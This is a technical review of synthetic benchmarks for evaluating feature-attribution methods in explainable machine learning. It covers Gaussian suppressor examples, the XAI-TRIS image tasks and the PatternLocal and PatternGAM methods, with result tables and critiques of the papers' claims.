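Agarwal and colleagues tried to design data on which an accurate model has to use the intended features. Their generator draws points from Gaussian clusters that lie far apart. Within each cluster, the features are independent and have variance 1. For each cluster, the generator picks on average a quarter of the features to influence the labels and gives them random weights. These features are the known answer for every point in the cluster.

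Independence prevents the problem with A, B, C and D, because a model can no longer use C in place of A. Agarwal and colleagues state a theorem that the most accurate model trained on such data will follow the known answer in each cluster. Their main text makes the stronger claim that this holds for "any accurate model". *XAI-Units* points out that the imperfect models people actually train are not guaranteed to do the same. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example with four Gaussian clusters in which the intended importance scores do not match the trained model's decision boundary.

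*T-Explainer* (2024) used the generator to make a dataset with 20 features, and two models each reached 83.5% accuracy on it. The paper treats higher accuracy as a reason to assume that a model follows the design, but 83.5% could be close to the best possible accuracy or far below it, depending on how predictable the labels are.

The theorem relies on independent features, which also limits what the benchmark can test. Without correlated noise there are no suppressors, so the benchmark can't detect when a method assigns importance to them. The generator can also produce correlated features, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

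*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) takes the known answer from the formula that generates the labels. Each dataset has 5,000 examples with 20 features and three classes. The formula gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after Gaussian noise is added. The scores use weighted sums of five features in the first task, curves and products of five in the second, and products and sums of six in the third. The remaining features are pure noise.

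A feature's true importance for one example is the gradient of the correct class's score multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. Katakam takes the absolute values and scales them to add up to 1. Neural networks trained on the three datasets reached accuracies of 92%, 85% and 84%.

Katakam's method, AGOP-IxG, takes the network's gradient for one example and filters it, keeping the directions in which gradients are large across the training data. It then multiplies the result by each feature's distance from its average. The table compares AGOP-IxG with four standard methods, using the average rank correlation with the true importance and the share of the total score given to noise features.

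| Method | Sums: rank | Sums: noise | Curves: rank | Curves: noise | Products: rank | Products: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 7% | 0.52 | 24% | 0.53 | 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 16% | 0.51 | 41% | 0.47 | 50% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 17% | 0.36 | 62% | 0.23 | 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 25% | 0.40 | 45% | 0.43 | 53% |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 30% | 0.40 | 46% | 0.43 | 54% |

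The last row helps separate the model's errors from the method's. Because the features are standardised, gradient × input is the same calculation that produced the known answer, applied to the network instead of the true formula. If the network had learned the true formula, this method would assign nothing to the noise features. The 30% to 54% it assigned to them must therefore come from the network, whose output changes when these features change.

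Memorisation is a likely reason. In the two harder tasks, the network classified every training example correctly, including those whose labels the random noise had changed, which it could only do by fitting the noise. A network that has memorised wrong labels may well make more test errors than the true formula, so perfect training accuracy is not enough to support Katakam's conclusion that the remaining test errors were unavoidable. Testing the true formula on the same test labels would show whether the network does worse, and by how much.

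This also changes what AGOP-IxG's low noise scores mean. Filtering out gradient directions that are small across the training data brings the scores closer to the true formula, but it may also hide the network's real dependence on noise features. The filtering therefore helps a scientist who wants to learn about the data, but it could mislead an engineer who is checking whether the network has memorised its training data.

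Katakam scores only correctly classified examples because the network may use different features when it makes a mistake. But the network can also classify an example correctly using the wrong features.

### Benchmarks that take the answer from the model

Another approach is to keep the known distribution but calculate the answer for the trained model. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) does this with a benchmark called XAI-Bench. The benchmark generates Gaussian features with a chosen correlation, makes labels from several linear and non-linear formulas, and trains a model. The reference answer is that model's conditional Shapley values, which are calculated from its outputs using Gaussian formulas for the distribution of the missing features. An attribution method is therefore not marked down when the model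 has learned the wrong formula.

Agarwal and colleagues object that models trained on XAI-Bench data may not follow the data's true explanation. This is a problem for anyone who uses the label formula as the correct answer, but not for the reference Shapley values, which are calculated from the trained model. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) still uses XAI-Bench's Gaussian datasets to compare explanations from several kinds of neural network.

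For a neural network and features with a correlation of 0.5, Liu and colleagues found that standard SHAP scores correlated at 0.81 with the reference values. A version that accounts for dependence between features reached 0.93, and LIME reached 0.71. breakDown did worst, at −0.13, but came first on another of the benchmark's five measures, which checks whether adding features in order of importance changes the output by the expected amounts. Removing the model error did not identify a single best method, because the five measures define a good explanation differently.

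Miró-Nicolau and colleagues make a related criticism of benchmarks that define the answer independently of the model. They want explanations to describe the features that influence a model's prediction rather than those responsible for the target, even if the model relies on spurious correlations. They include XAI-Bench in this criticism, although its reference Shapley values do depend on the model.

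One solution is to change the inputs and measure how the trained model's output changes. In the test with tabular data, each of three features takes values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. A feature's true importance is the size of the change in the model's output when that feature is lowered by one step. The generator could have produced all the altered inputs, so the model is not being tested on unfamiliar ones.

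On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the gradient scored 0.98, integrated gradients 0.64, SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. The change in output over such a small step is almost exactly the gradient times the step size, so the gradient was bound to score highest. The other methods measure the effect of larger changes, so their low scores do not show that they measured it badly. This benchmark would also count the suppressor in the running example as important.

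OpenXAI has the same weakness when it tests logistic regression, where it uses the model's coefficients as the true answer. On a credit dataset, the gradient got perfect scores for ranking features, while SHAP put only 60% of feature pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for random scores. But SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its average, so even a perfect SHAP calculation would rank the features differently from the coefficients.

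### Building the model by hand

*XAI-Units* avoids training. It pairs each tabular dataset with a small neural network whose weights the developers set by hand, so that the network follows a known rule exactly. They consider a hand-built model necessary because many different models can fit the same data.

Each pair tests one kind of behaviour. In one, a categorical feature can cancel the effect of a numerical one. The developers compare this to a hospital model that usually treats a normal temperature as a good sign but should ignore it if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In another, some features add the same amount to the score of every class. They affect the network's internal calculations but never its predicted probabilities, so a good attribution method should assign them zero importance.

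If a method fails one of these tests, the cause is the method, its software or the chosen definition of importance, because the network is built by hand rather than trained. The tests also revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implemented one of the methods. A method that passes may still perform poorly on a trained network, which can contain memorised labels and half-learned rules, so *XAI-Units* also includes trained versions of its models for comparison.

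### How to find the source of a wrong score

With Gaussian data, a researcher can run the same attribution method on the trained model and the best possible rule. If the method gives the wrong answer for both, it is probably measuring something other than the intended target. If it is right for the best rule but wrong for the trained model, the model has probably learned a different rule. The activation pattern of the penalised regression is an example of the second case.

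Comparing accuracies is a useful first check but not sufficient, because the penalised model is only 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the best classifier. Comparing the outputs is more sensitive. The best classifier's output is uncorrelated with feature 2, while the penalised model's output has a correlation of 0.21 with it, which would be clear from a test set of 1,000 examples.

Repeating the whole experiment with new random data shows how much of a result is due to chance. Katakam used four repetitions. In the task with curves, AGOP-IxG and SHAP had rank correlations of 0.516 and 0.511, but each typically varied by 0.004 or 0.005 between repetitions, so the difference is too small to rank them. Even 50 repetitions may not be enough. In Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's study, the typical uncertainty in a scenario's average rank correlation was 0.003 for conditional importance but 0.026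 for Shapley shares. Retraining on the same data with a different random starting point separately checks whether equally good models rely on different features.

Changing the sample size helps identify what kind of error remains. A larger test set reduces only the estimation error, while a larger training set can also reduce the model error. In the running example, the chance error in feature 2's activation pattern falls from 0.07 with 100 training examples to about 0.02 with 1,000 and 0.007 with 10,000. The error caused by the penalty does not shrink if the researcher increases the penalty in proportion to the number of examples. More data also would not help the elastic net find products of independent features, because a linear model cannot represent them.

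## What changes when the classes differ in covariance or the task is non-linear?

The best rule in the running example is linear because both classes have the same covariance matrix. If the covariance depends on the class, the best rule is usually non-linear. A feature can then carry information about the class even if its mean is the same in both classes, and two features can together carry information that neither carries alone.

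### Two features that are informative only as a pair

Suppose two features have mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, but their correlation is +0.8 in class +1 and −0.8 in class −1. The exponent of a Gaussian with correlation *c* is

−(*x*₁² − 2*c* *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / 2(1 − *c*²)

Since *c*² is the same in both classes, the squares cancel when we subtract one exponent from the other. Only the product remains:

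log ratio = 2 × 0.8 × *x*₁*x*₂ / (1 − 0.8²) = 4.44 *x*₁*x*₂

The best rule therefore chooses class +1 when the two features have the same sign and class −1 otherwise. At the point (1, 1), class +1 has a probability of 98.8%. Two Gaussian features with mean zero and correlation *c* have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(*c*)/π, so the rule is 79.5% accurate for a correlation of 0.8.

Each feature alone follows the same bell curve in both classes, so it is independent of the class. A method with the statistical association property would therefore give neither feature any importance, although losing either one would reduce a classifier's accuracy from 79.5% to 50%. Under the other definitions, both features are important. Each feature's conditional importance is everything that the two explain together, and its Shapley share is half of that.

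The methods that correctly handled the suppressor fail here. The output *x*₁*x*₂, which leads to the same decisions, has zero covariance with either feature, so its activation pattern is (0, 0). The average of feature 2 at a given value of feature 1 is 0.8*x*₁ in one class and −0.8*x*₁ in the other. These cancel, so the M-plots are flat and FIRM is also zero. Integrated gradients and both kinds of Shapley value, however, split the output equally between the features, and shuffling either feature reduces the classifier's accuracy to chance.

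### A feature that differs only in its spread

This problem is easily confused with a milder one. Suppose a single feature has mean 0 in both classes, but a variance of 4 in class +1 and 1 in class −1. Values far from zero in either direction suggest class +1. The best rule is to choose class +1 when the feature is more than 1.36 from zero, which is right 66% of the time.

This feature is associated with the class, so a method may credit it under the statistical association property. But its high and low values balance out, so its covariance with the label is zero and the activation pattern misses it. An M-plot shows it, because the log ratio of the two bell curves is a parabola, 0.375*x*² − 0.693.

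| Method | Suppressor in the running example | Feature with a different spread | Pair with a different correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern | No credit | No credit | No credit |
| M-plot, FIRM | No credit | Credit | No credit |
| Partial dependence | Credit | Credit | No credit |
| Gradient, integrated gradients, Shapley values, permutation importance | Credit | Credit | Credit |

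A better measure of association, such as the covariance between the label and the squared feature, solves the problem in the middle column, but no measure computed from one feature at a time can solve the problem in the right column.

### Can a definition credit the pair and still reject suppressors?

Martin and Haufe concede this limitation when they call single-feature importance insufficient. The concession matters because Haufe co-authored much of the work arguing for the statistical association property. But they doubt that any method can safely attribute importance to combinations of features from the data and the model alone.

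The Gaussian pair shows why. Here is one way to generate it. Let feature 2 be pure noise *u*, drawn without regard to the class, and let

feature 1 = 0.8 · *y* · *u* + 0.6 · *v*

where *v* is a second, independent noise term and both have variance 1. This gives exactly the distribution above, with unit variances and a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8. In this recipe, feature 2 behaves like a suppressor. The class never affects it, and it helps only because it reveals which way the noise has turned the signal in feature 1. But swapping the two features in the recipe gives the same distribution, and now feature 1 is the suppressor.

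No calculation on the data can distinguish the two recipes, and the best classifier is the same for both. A method that uses only the data and the classifier must therefore either assign importance to both features, which is wrong for one of them under each recipe, or assign it to neither, which leaves out the only information available. Causal-context Shapley values can separate the cases, but only because the user supplies the recipe as a causal diagram.

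Crediting the two features as a pair also avoids the choice, because together they are associated with the class under both recipes.

### Shapes hidden in noise

Images pose both problems on a larger scale. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the earlier 8-by-8 benchmark to images of 64 by 64 pixels and to tasks that a linear classifier cannot solve. The classes differ in tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. One is shaped like a T and the other like an L. There are four tasks:

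| Task | How the classes differ | What a single pixel reveals with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| LIN | A T in the upper left or an L in the lower right | A shift in its mean |
| MULT | The same, but the shape dims the noise instead of being added to it | A change in its spread |
| RIGID | A T or an L at a random place and in a random rotation | Almost nothing |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, with equal signs in one class and opposite signs in the other | Nothing |

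XOR is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The XOR task closely resembles the Gaussian pair. Pixels in the T and the L are each bright and dark equally often in both classes, but whether a T pixel matches an L pixel depends on the class.

In the three additive tasks, an image is

α × shape + (1 − α) × background

after scaling both components to the same overall size. The background is white Gaussian noise, in which all pixels are independent, or Gaussian noise blurred over about 10 pixels, or a greyscale photograph. The blurred noise creates suppressors, because a pixel just outside a shape reveals much of the noise inside it. Photographs contain similar features. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting, weather and objects that hide part of the thing to be recognised.

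The ground truth is the set of pixels that the shapes cover, including a narrow blurred edge. In LIN and MULT it includes both locations in every image, since the absence of the T is as informative as the presence of the L. Clark and colleagues state that for the three tasks with fixed positions, this definition is equivalent to requiring an association between a pixel and the target. That is true of LIN and MULT but not of XOR, where every pixel has the same distribution in both classes. Their formal requirement does cover XOR, because it also admits features associated with the target "by construction", which relies on the designer's knowledge of how the data were generated instead of single-feature association.

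### How the classifiers and the explanations did

Each dataset has 40,000 images, 36,000 of them for training. Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier (for LIN only), a four-layer fully connected network, and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image. They set the shape strength α separately for each task and background so that average accuracy reached at least 80%.

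| Task | α, white noise | Accuracy, white noise | α, blurred noise | Accuracy, blurred noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | 0.03 | 90.1% | 0.02 | 99.9% |
| MULT | 0.64 | 100.0% | 0.04 | 98.5% |
| RIGID | 0.575 | 100.0% | 0.375 | 100.0% |
| XOR | 0.1 | 100.0% | 0.1 | 100.0% |

These accuracies are for the convolutional network. The fully connected network scored lower on some tasks, with 85.8% on MULT and 88.9% on RIGID in white noise. In LIN, the classifiers did better with blurred noise even though the shape was fainter. This would be expected if they use surrounding pixels to estimate the background and subtract it, as the classifier in the running example does with feature 2.

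The benchmark covers sixteen attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Clark and colleagues compared them with four maps that do not depend on the model: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors. They scored only images that every suitable classifier got right.

Two of the measures were not in the earlier benchmark. The earth mover's distance is the work it would take to move the importance scores onto the shape if they were a pile of sand. Importance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that lies on the shape, so it doesn't penalise a map for leaving out part of the shape. The two shapes in an XOR image cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, so a map that spreads its score evenly over the image would get about 12.5%, or slightly more with the blurred edges.

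No method was best overall. Within most combinations of task and network, the methods performed about equally well, and many did not clearly beat the maps that ignore the model. The Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the methods on RIGID and XOR when the noise was blurred. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best on XOR but poorly on RIGID, where the shape moves around.

PatternNet succeeds on XOR despite the zero activation pattern of the Gaussian pair because it calculates a pattern for each neuron. A hidden neuron that adds the two features covaries with both of them, even though the final output covaries with neither. The task also suits PatternNet because both shapes are always in the same place, so a nearly fixed map is correct for every image.

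The Laplace filter succeeds partly because of the benchmark's design. Noise blurred over 10 pixels has no sharp edges, so most of what an edge detector picks up belongs to a shape. The shapes in RIGID are also very conspicuous, accounting for about 65% of the sum of squared pixel values in white noise and 26% in blurred noise at the chosen strengths. Clark and colleagues advise taking the RIGID results "with a pinch of salt" because real objects rarely stand out this much. The result still counts against the attribution methods, which did no better than the filter even though they had access to the trained network and the filter did not.

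### Do suppressors explain the drop?

Most methods did worse with blurred noise than with white noise, and Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors. The largest difference was on RIGID, but the shape there was also fainter with blurred noise (a strength of 0.375 instead of 0.575), which could lower the scores even without suppressors. LIN and MULT have the same problem, and only XOR uses the same strength for both kinds of Gaussian noise. Clark and colleagues note that one could instead use the same strength for all backgrounds.

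*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* later did this for XOR, keeping the strength at 0.2 in a smaller, 8-by-8 version of the images and gradually replacing white noise with blurred noise. All the existing methods got worse as the share of blurred noise grew, which is better evidence that the correlation itself does harm.

Explanation quality also depended on the network. On RIGID, explanations were much better for the convolutional network than for the fully connected one, while on XOR and MULT they were relatively better for the fully connected network. Explanation maps can thus differ greatly between two networks that classify equally well. Since the benchmark takes its ground truth from the data, it doesn't show how much of this difference arises because the networks use different pixels and how much comes from errors in the explanations.

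### PatternLocal

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* proposes PatternLocal, which applies the idea of the activation pattern around one input at a time. It has two steps:

1. Fit a linear model to the network's output near the input, as LIME does. This gives weights *w*.
2. Take real training examples, count those close to the input more heavily, and calculate how each feature varies with the linear model's output *w*ᵀ*x* among them.

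The score of feature *j* is

local covariance of *x*ⱼ and *w*ᵀ*x* / (local variance of *w*ᵀ*x* + λ)

where λ is a penalty that keeps the estimate stable when few examples are nearby. The second step uses the linear model's output, not the true label, because scores based on the label would explain the task and not the network.

PatternLocal can credit features that matter only in combination. In the Gaussian pair, refitting each feature to the target on its own would give both features zero. But near the point (1, 2), the output *x*₁*x*₂ has a slope of 2 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, so the linear model uses both. Because the features are uncorrelated over the whole dataset, the second step keeps these proportions if it counts all examples equally. Martin and Haufe summarise PatternLocal, the activation pattern and PatternGAM as refitting each feature to the target on its own, which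 is too simple for PatternLocal.

### The three-feature example

To show that PatternLocal also rejects suppressors, the paper combines the two problems. It uses three independent Gaussian numbers, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *d*, each with mean 0 (here also with variance 1), and sets

*x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*

*x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d*

*x*₃ = *d*

The class is the sign of *s*₁*s*₂. Feature 3 contains only noise, but the classifier needs it to clean up the other two:

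(*x*₁ − *x*₃)(*x*₂ + *x*₃) = *s*₁*s*₂

The paper calls feature 3 a suppressor because it has no association with the class on its own, but this is also true of features 1 and 2. Feature 3 differs because features 1 and 2 are informative together without it, while it adds no information to either of them alone.

Suppose *s*₁ = 1, *s*₂ = −1 and *d* = 0.5, so that the input is (1.5, −1.5, 0.5). The gradient of the product is

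*w* = (*x*₂ + *x*₃, *x*₁ − *x*₃, *x*₁ − *x*₂ − 2*x*₃) = (−1, 1, 2)

The suppressor therefore gets twice the score of either informative feature. In the second step, the paper uses the covariances between the features, which are 1 between features 3 and 1, −1 between features 3 and 2, and 1 for feature 3 with itself. The covariance of feature 3 with the linear model's output is then

1 × (−1) − 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 0

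The same calculation gives −1 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. The cancellation occurs for every input because *w*₁ − *w*₂ + *w*₃ is always zero.

### Where the cancellation breaks down

Those covariances describe the whole dataset, while the method is supposed to use a neighbourhood of the input. The paper uses them for any weighting that depends only on distance, but they change whenever nearby examples get more weight.

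The reason is the same collider bias that linked breakfast to diabetes. Feature 1 is the sum of *s*₁ and *d*. Among examples where feature 1 is close to 1.5, a higher *d* means a lower *s*₁, so the two are no longer independent. The noise in feature 3 then depends on the signal.

With a bell-shaped weighting, the local distribution is again Gaussian, and its covariance matrix is

(Σₓ⁻¹ + I / *h*²)⁻¹

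where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the three features over the whole dataset, *h* is the standard deviation of the weighting and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this matrix by *w* = (−1, 1, 2) gives features 1 and 2 scores of equal size, and the suppressor a score 2 / (1 + *h*²) times as large:

| Width of the neighbourhood, *h* | Suppressor's score relative to features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
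| Close to 0 (the gradient) | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.08 |
| Whole dataset | 0 |

When the neighbourhood is as wide as one standard deviation of the noise, PatternLocal gives the suppressor the same importance as the informative features. The paper also reports a simulation with 2,500 examples in which the suppressor scored almost zero, which would fit a wide neighbourhood.

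So the example supports a slightly different method that takes the weights from near the input but the covariances from the whole dataset. This works here because *d* enters the features in the same way everywhere. If the noise behaved differently in different regions, a global covariance would be wrong and a local one would bring back the bias. PatternLocal lets the user choose the width, so its covariances can fall anywhere between local and global.

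### How PatternLocal did on the benchmarks

The paper tested PatternLocal on LIN, RIGID and XOR with both kinds of Gaussian noise, using networks with at least 90% accuracy. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on XOR, and on RIGID with white noise. On RIGID with blurred noise, it beat the other attribution methods but was no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes worse. When blurred noise was gradually added to XOR, only PatternLocal's scores stayed stable.

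These results depend on tuning that a user could not repeat on real data, where the true shapes are unknown. For each dataset and network, a search tried 200 combinations of settings and kept the one whose maps came closest to the known shapes in the validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and the plain gradient and the edge detectors had none. A user who had to guess the width of the neighbourhood might get much worse maps, as the three-feature example suggests.

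A second test used brain scans of healthy adults, to which other researchers had added three to five artificial lesions per image. A convolutional network classified the lesions as rounded or irregular. To keep the calculation feasible, PatternLocal and LIME scored superpixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. In the table, lower numbers are better. "Distance" is the earth mover's distance to the lesions as a fraction of the largest possible distance, and "outside" is the share of the score outside them.

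| Method | Distance, all scores | Outside, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal came eighth of nine methods on both measures. When only scores above 0.9 on a scale up to 1 counted, it had the smallest distance. Integrated gradients still put less of its score outside the lesions, though this varied greatly between images. The paper argues that the threshold is more realistic because people look mainly at the most prominent patches. That is reasonable, but the table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" on both benchmarks. The comparison with LIME is more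 convincing because both methods scored superpixels and PatternLocal did better on every measure, though only slightly when all scores counted.

The final version also applies the method to recordings of brain activity from people imagining movements, and its abstract describes the explanations as "physiologically plausible". The correct explanations for these recordings are unknown, so the method's explanations can only be checked against expectations.

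PatternLocal needs enough representative training data near each input, and private data may be impossible to share. Like causal-context Shapley values, PatternLocal also needs each feature to mean the same thing in every example. This is nearly true of brain scans in a standard position, but not of ordinary photographs.

### PatternGAM

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, take a different approach and restrict the kind of model. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each feature, and optionally a surface for each pair of features:

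transformed prediction = sum of *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + sum of *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

For a classifier, the transformed prediction is usually the log odds. Many people consider GAMs interpretable because they can plot each curve and see how the prediction depends on a feature. But the curve for a suppressor is not flat. In the running example, the best classifier is itself a GAM, and its curve for feature 2 is a downward-sloping line.

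Clark and colleagues first extend the activation pattern to these models by replacing each feature with its curve:

score of feature *j* = Cov(*f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ), transformed prediction) / Var(transformed prediction)

This gives feature 2 in the running example a score of zero, since the output is independent of it. It gives a nonzero score to the feature whose spread differs between the classes. That feature has no covariance with the output, but the model's curve for it is a parabola, whose values do covary with the output.

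The size of this score depends on the arbitrary scale of the curves. PatternGAM therefore refits each curve to the target by itself, using a logistic regression with only two numbers to estimate:

corrected curve = *b*ⱼ*f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + *d*ⱼ

If the curve alone predicts nothing, *b*ⱼ is zero and the corrected curve is flat. The data determine the curve's height and direction, but its shape still comes from the model.

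Refitting can change a proxy's credit abruptly. If the model's curve for a proxy is exactly flat, the proxy gets no credit because there is nothing to rescale. But if training has left a slope of 0.001, an unpenalised refit scales it up to match the proxy's full association with the target. A trained model rarely has a slope of exactly zero, so PatternGAM will often credit features that the model hardly uses. Clark and colleagues show such a case in the MIMIC-IV hospital records, where one feature predicted death on its own but the full model made little use of it. The same model also included a classical suppressor and a feature whose effect in the model ran opposite to its association with death.

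Pair terms let a GAM handle combinations of features. For the Gaussian pair, a GAM without them learns nothing, because neither feature predicts the class alone. With a pair term, the GAM learns the surface 4.44*x*₁*x*₂, which predicts the class well, and the credit goes to the two features jointly.

The same idea solves PatternLocal's three-feature example without a neighbourhood. Multiplying out the classifier's formula gives

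(*x*₁ − *x*₃)(*x*₂ + *x*₃) = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃ − *x*₂*x*₃ − *x*₃²

Each of the last three terms contains only *d* and at most one of *s*₁ and *s*₂, so it is independent of the class and gets zero after refitting. Only *x*₁*x*₂ is associated with the class, so features 1 and 2 get all the credit. PatternQLR, a related method in the same paper, is designed for polynomial models like this one.

The paper reports significant improvements over popular attribution methods on the XAI-TRIS images, measured with a version of the earth mover's distance that doesn't penalise a map for missing part of a shape. So a good score isn't evidence that the method finds everything relevant.

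PatternGAM's main restriction is that it only explains additive models, so someone with a trained deep network would have to replace the network with a GAM or approximate it with one. Interactions between pixels are also hard to cover, because an image of 4,096 pixels has more than eight million pairs, too many to fit without first choosing among them. Pairwise terms are not always enough. If the class is the product of three coin flips with values −1 and +1, it is independent of every coin and every pair of coins, so only a term for all three would get credit.
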